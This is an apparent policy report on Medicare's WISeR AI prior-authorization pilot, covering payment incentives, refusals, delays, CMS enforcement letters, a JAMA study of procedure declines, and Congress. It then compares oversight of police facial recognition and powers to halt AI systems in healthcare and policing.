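| Share of wrong refusals that are reversed (assumed) | Average earnings per wrong refusal | Penalty per reversal needed to cancel them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $250 | $313 |
| 50% | $625 | $1,250 |
| 10% | $1,125 | $11,250 |

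A modest penalty would be enough if most doctors challenge wrong refusals, but it would have to be many times the payment if few do, as with Medicare Advantage appeals. Resubmitting a request is easier than appealing, so the share challenged under WISeR is probably well above the lowest row, but CMS has not published it.

These figures point to a financial incentive to refuse requests, but nobody has shown that a WISeR company refused one in order to earn more. The clinicians who sign refusals have licences to protect, and the companies want to keep their contracts. Paying from savings also benefits taxpayers, because Medicare owes nothing to a company that saves nothing.

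But under this method, CMS can count savings that never happened. It treats the average cost of a refused service as money saved, whatever care the patient needs next. A New Jersey doctor told CBS News that one patient had already gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time a back procedure was approved. The company could still have earned a payment if it had refused that request.

### Other ways to pay reviewers

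According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026), Medicare's ordinary regional contractors also review claims, but Medicare reimburses them for the cost. A contractor paid this way gains nothing by refusing a claim. It also has little reason to work quickly or invest in better software, which is part of what CMS hoped technology companies would do.

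*Is WISeR Wise?*, by the consultancy PYA, compares the pilot with Medicare's recovery auditors, who search for improper payments and keep a percentage of what they recover, and whom critics call "bounty hunters". Their incentive resembles WISeR's, but they work after treatment, so a mistake costs the hospital money rather than leaving a patient in pain. Medicare also pays them for finding underpayments, which gives them a reason to look for errors in both directions.

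A fixed fee for each request, the same for approvals and refusals, would be safer for WISeR. On its own, though, it would reward companies for deciding as cheaply as possible. CMS could hold back part of the fee, say 20 percent, and pay it only if independent doctors agreed with a random sample of the company's decisions. The sample would need to include approvals, because otherwise a company could avoid criticism by approving everything.

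CMS could instead pay from the savings left after subtracting the cost of any related care in the following year. That would discourage companies from refusing an injection that keeps someone out of hospital. But it would delay payment, and the savings would be harder to calculate because older patients go to hospital for many reasons. The fixed fee is therefore the better starting point.

### The first months of WISeR

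Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and blamed changing requirements and unclear lines of authority. CMS kept the start date, and Innovaccer was still finishing some features in April, according to EFF.

The company's plan to approve every request in the meantime was sensible for patients, but it meant that Medicare's programme against waste at first checked nothing in Ohio. Ohio providers still reported long waits. One had waited more than a month and a half for the tracking number that Medicare's claims system generates for each request. Much of the early trouble seems to have come from ordinary computer systems rather than AI.

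CMS had promised decisions within 72 hours. EFF found that several companies missed this target for many requests and one request went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that had previously taken about two weeks. The state's hospital association, which ran the survey, and the Democratic senator who published it are critics of the pilot, but CMS's own records support the complaint about delays.

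CMS did confront the companies. It sent letters to four of the six between January and March. EFF published them in October as part of a release of more than 800 pages, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, describe. Hanson reports what the letters contained:

- Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on February 6, some of them 23 days old.
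- Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients by February 27, as far as CMS could establish.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals.
- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a corrective action plan, meaning a written schedule of repairs, and threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. CMS later also ordered a corrective action plan from Virtix for slow decisions, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The newsletter called this the agency's first acknowledgment of failure because the earlier letters were not publicly known.

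Patients and doctors could not have known in February that the agency shared their concerns. A regulator that publishes its warnings helps other doctors recognise and report the same fault. CMS could publish each letter with the company's reply, after removing patient details.

Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports that one Washington contractor approved 47 percent of requests, while Medicare Advantage plans approve more than 90 percent. Some difference is unsurprising, because CMS picked these services on suspicion of overuse and many early refusals may have resulted from missing paperwork.

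In Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved at first, and 84 percent after physicians reviewed the initial refusals, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative. If those figures are right, physicians reversed more than half of the initial refusals. The figures cover one state over a short period, so they may not represent the whole pilot.

Doctors also suspect that AI caused some refusals. A radiologist in Oklahoma told CBS News that he recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. In Arizona, a refusal mentioned the patient's mid-back when the request was for a neck injection. Tired human reviewers can make such mistakes too. The head of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, said he had not heard of any errors that AI had invented. CMS could settle such disputes by requiring companies to keep the software's summary and recommendation with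 each decision.

CMS requires companies to report data and security incidents immediately, or within an hour of learning about them. That rule does not cover harm to patients from wrong refusals. The agency monitors broader outcomes and surveys doctors, but it relied heavily on complaints to discover the early problems. CMS would get earlier warning if companies had to report every case in which a delay or refusal led to an emergency admission.

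### The fall in procedures

The first independent study of WISeR's effects appeared as a research letter in *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other services on the list by 19.5 percent relative to the other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026).

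The comparison with other states rules out most national trends, such as a change in medical opinion about injections. The researchers also found no real drop in services that CMS had planned to include but never did. That makes the approval requirement the most likely cause.

Some of the effect may be temporary. According to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, the gap for injections fell from about 21 percent in the first three months to about 9 percent in the next three. Delays in the early weeks probably explain part of the drop. The gap for other services barely changed, from 21 to 18 percent.

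The figures may also overstate how much care patients lost. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who has regular injections for back pain, told CBS News that he might go to Kansas in future to avoid the approval process. If he did, the researchers would count one fewer injection in Oklahoma and one more in a comparison state, even though he had received the same care.

Lower volume does not show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, as Neprash herself has said. To find out, CMS could ask independent doctors to judge a sample of refused requests, and check whether patients in the six states later had more emergency visits, surgery or painkiller prescriptions. The agency has said it may track such outcomes. It should do so before it adds any services, because volume would fall even if a company refused requests at random.

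### Congress and the future of WISeR

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that CMS had to submit its notice launching WISeR to Congress as a new rule (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). This let opponents seek repeal through a fast procedure that needs only a simple majority. The Senate rejected their resolution in July, 50 to 46, along party lines.

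Opposition was less partisan in the House of Representatives. On June 9 the Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a ban on federal funding for WISeR, according to *Physicians vs. prior authorization* in Becker's ASC. The bill stalled, as a similar one had in the previous budget. Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running, but that law expires on December 11, 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, but any later repeal would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

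As of early December, WISeR is still operating. In April CMS postponed two services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure. In its 2025 planning papers, CMS considered adding more urgent services later, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Adding these would end the pilot's exclusion of care that cannot wait, which is one of its better safeguards.

CMS can end the WISeR pilot without Congress. Its innovation centre ended four other models early in 2025, according to Holland & Knight's *What WISeR Means For Healthcare Providers, Patients And Policymakers* (2026). But CMS designed WISeR and would take credit for its savings. An independent evaluator will study the pilot, and CMS will use the results to decide whether to expand it. Congress could oversee the pilot better if the evaluator reported to it directly.

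### Audits and inspections of the police

Several outside bodies inspect British police, but none is equivalent to CMS, which can stop paying a company that performs badly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can audit a force's use of personal data, order it to stop unlawful processing, and fine it. In a recent review of facial recognition, the ICO found that forces need better oversight, including checks on accuracy, bias, and whether they may lawfully use the images they search, according to Biometric Update.

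The High Court ruled against police retention of custody photographs in 2012. In 2026 Merseyside Police was still holding about 300,000 photographs that it should have deleted, and it has avoided deploying facial recognition because of them. The force discovered the number while assessing a phone app that checks faces on the street. The assessment caught the problem, but it had lasted 14 years after the ruling because no one outside the police was checking that they deleted the photographs.

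Fines have a limited effect on public bodies. In 2024 the ICO fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its entire workforce. The fine would have been £5.6 million without the ICO's policy of sparing public bodies large penalties. The policy is reasonable, because large fines would take money from policing, but it leaves forces with little to fear financially. An order to stop searching a database is a more precise sanction and costs the public less.

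The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, can look at more than data protection. It examined how forces used the biased face-search software and found that poor records made the benefits and harms hard to measure. Its reports can embarrass a chief constable, and the elected commissioner for the area must respond publicly within 56 days. But HMICFRS can only make recommendations, so it cannot order a force to stop using a system. The government has promised a new watchdog with stronger powers over facial recognition.

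Incident reporting is the clearest gap. The lack of reported wrongful arrests from the British national database means little if forces do not record what happened after a match. The American count of wrongful arrests comes mostly from lawsuits and journalists. Forces could report every case in which someone was arrested after a match and later released because of mistaken identity. That would take a few minutes per case and give regulators an error rate for arrests.

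### Courts, damages and funding

Courts can exclude evidence, award damages or order a force to change its methods. Exclusion helps only defendants whose cases reach a judge.

Damages can also compensate people whom police never charge, but they put limited pressure on individual officers. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that governments paid about 99.98 percent of the money plaintiffs recovered in the American civil rights cases against police that it studied. These payments may still influence a city's lawyers and insurers. In Robert Williams's case against Detroit, the settlement's new limits on arrests probably mattered more than the money, since they protect people who never sued.

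Threatening to withdraw funding could work faster, because police need money every year. American federal agencies can cut off grants to a police department that discriminates by race, but they rarely do, partly because the residents who suffered the discrimination would lose services too. A threat to withdraw only a particular technology, and leave the rest of the budget alone, would be more credible. In Britain the Home Office is expanding the supply of live facial recognition vans, and it could withdraw a van from any force that did not publish its alerts, mistaken stops and arrests.

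### Who can halt a system, and how fast

The table compares the main powers to stop a system in each sector.

| System | Who can halt it | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI medical device in the US | The developer, by recalling it; the FDA, by ordering the developer to stop distribution | An FDA order applies at once, with a hearing afterwards |
| WISeR contractor | CMS | CMS can remove a company at any time; it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay 15 days after the extended portal deadline |
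| Private insurer's coverage tool | The insurer; a regulator or court if the tool breaks the law | The nH Predict case began in 2023 and may not be ready for trial before December 2027 |
| High-risk system in the EU | The developer or deployer; a national authority | Once the duties apply, an authority can give the company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it |
| Facial recognition in the UK | The police force; the ICO; a court | Essex Police paused its own cameras; the Bridges case took more than two years |
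| Facial recognition in the US | The police department; a city council or state legislature; a court | Detroit's settlement came more than four years after Williams's arrest |

In both healthcare and policing, the organisation using an AI system can stop it within hours, but it usually has the most to lose from stopping it. Outside bodies act faster in healthcare when the software is a medical device or the government pays the company directly. Private insurers' coverage tools are more like police systems, where outside intervention may require a lawsuit that takes years.

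A rule can shorten the wait by setting the conditions for a pause in advance. For prior authorization, a request could count as approved if the company had not answered it within 72 hours. The company would then have a reason to hire enough reviewers, and a computer failure would cost Medicare some money instead of leaving patients waiting. To limit fraud, CMS could exclude doctors under investigation from automatic approval and check the claims later.

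For live facial recognition, the trigger could be the number of false alerts. If a force has told its regulator to expect one false alert per 6,000 faces and scans 24,000 people in a day, it should expect about four. At that rate, nine or more would occur on only about one such day in 50, so a ninth false alert could oblige the force to switch off the cameras until someone outside the force had checked the settings. Most of these pauses would be brief, and ordinary policing could continue during them.
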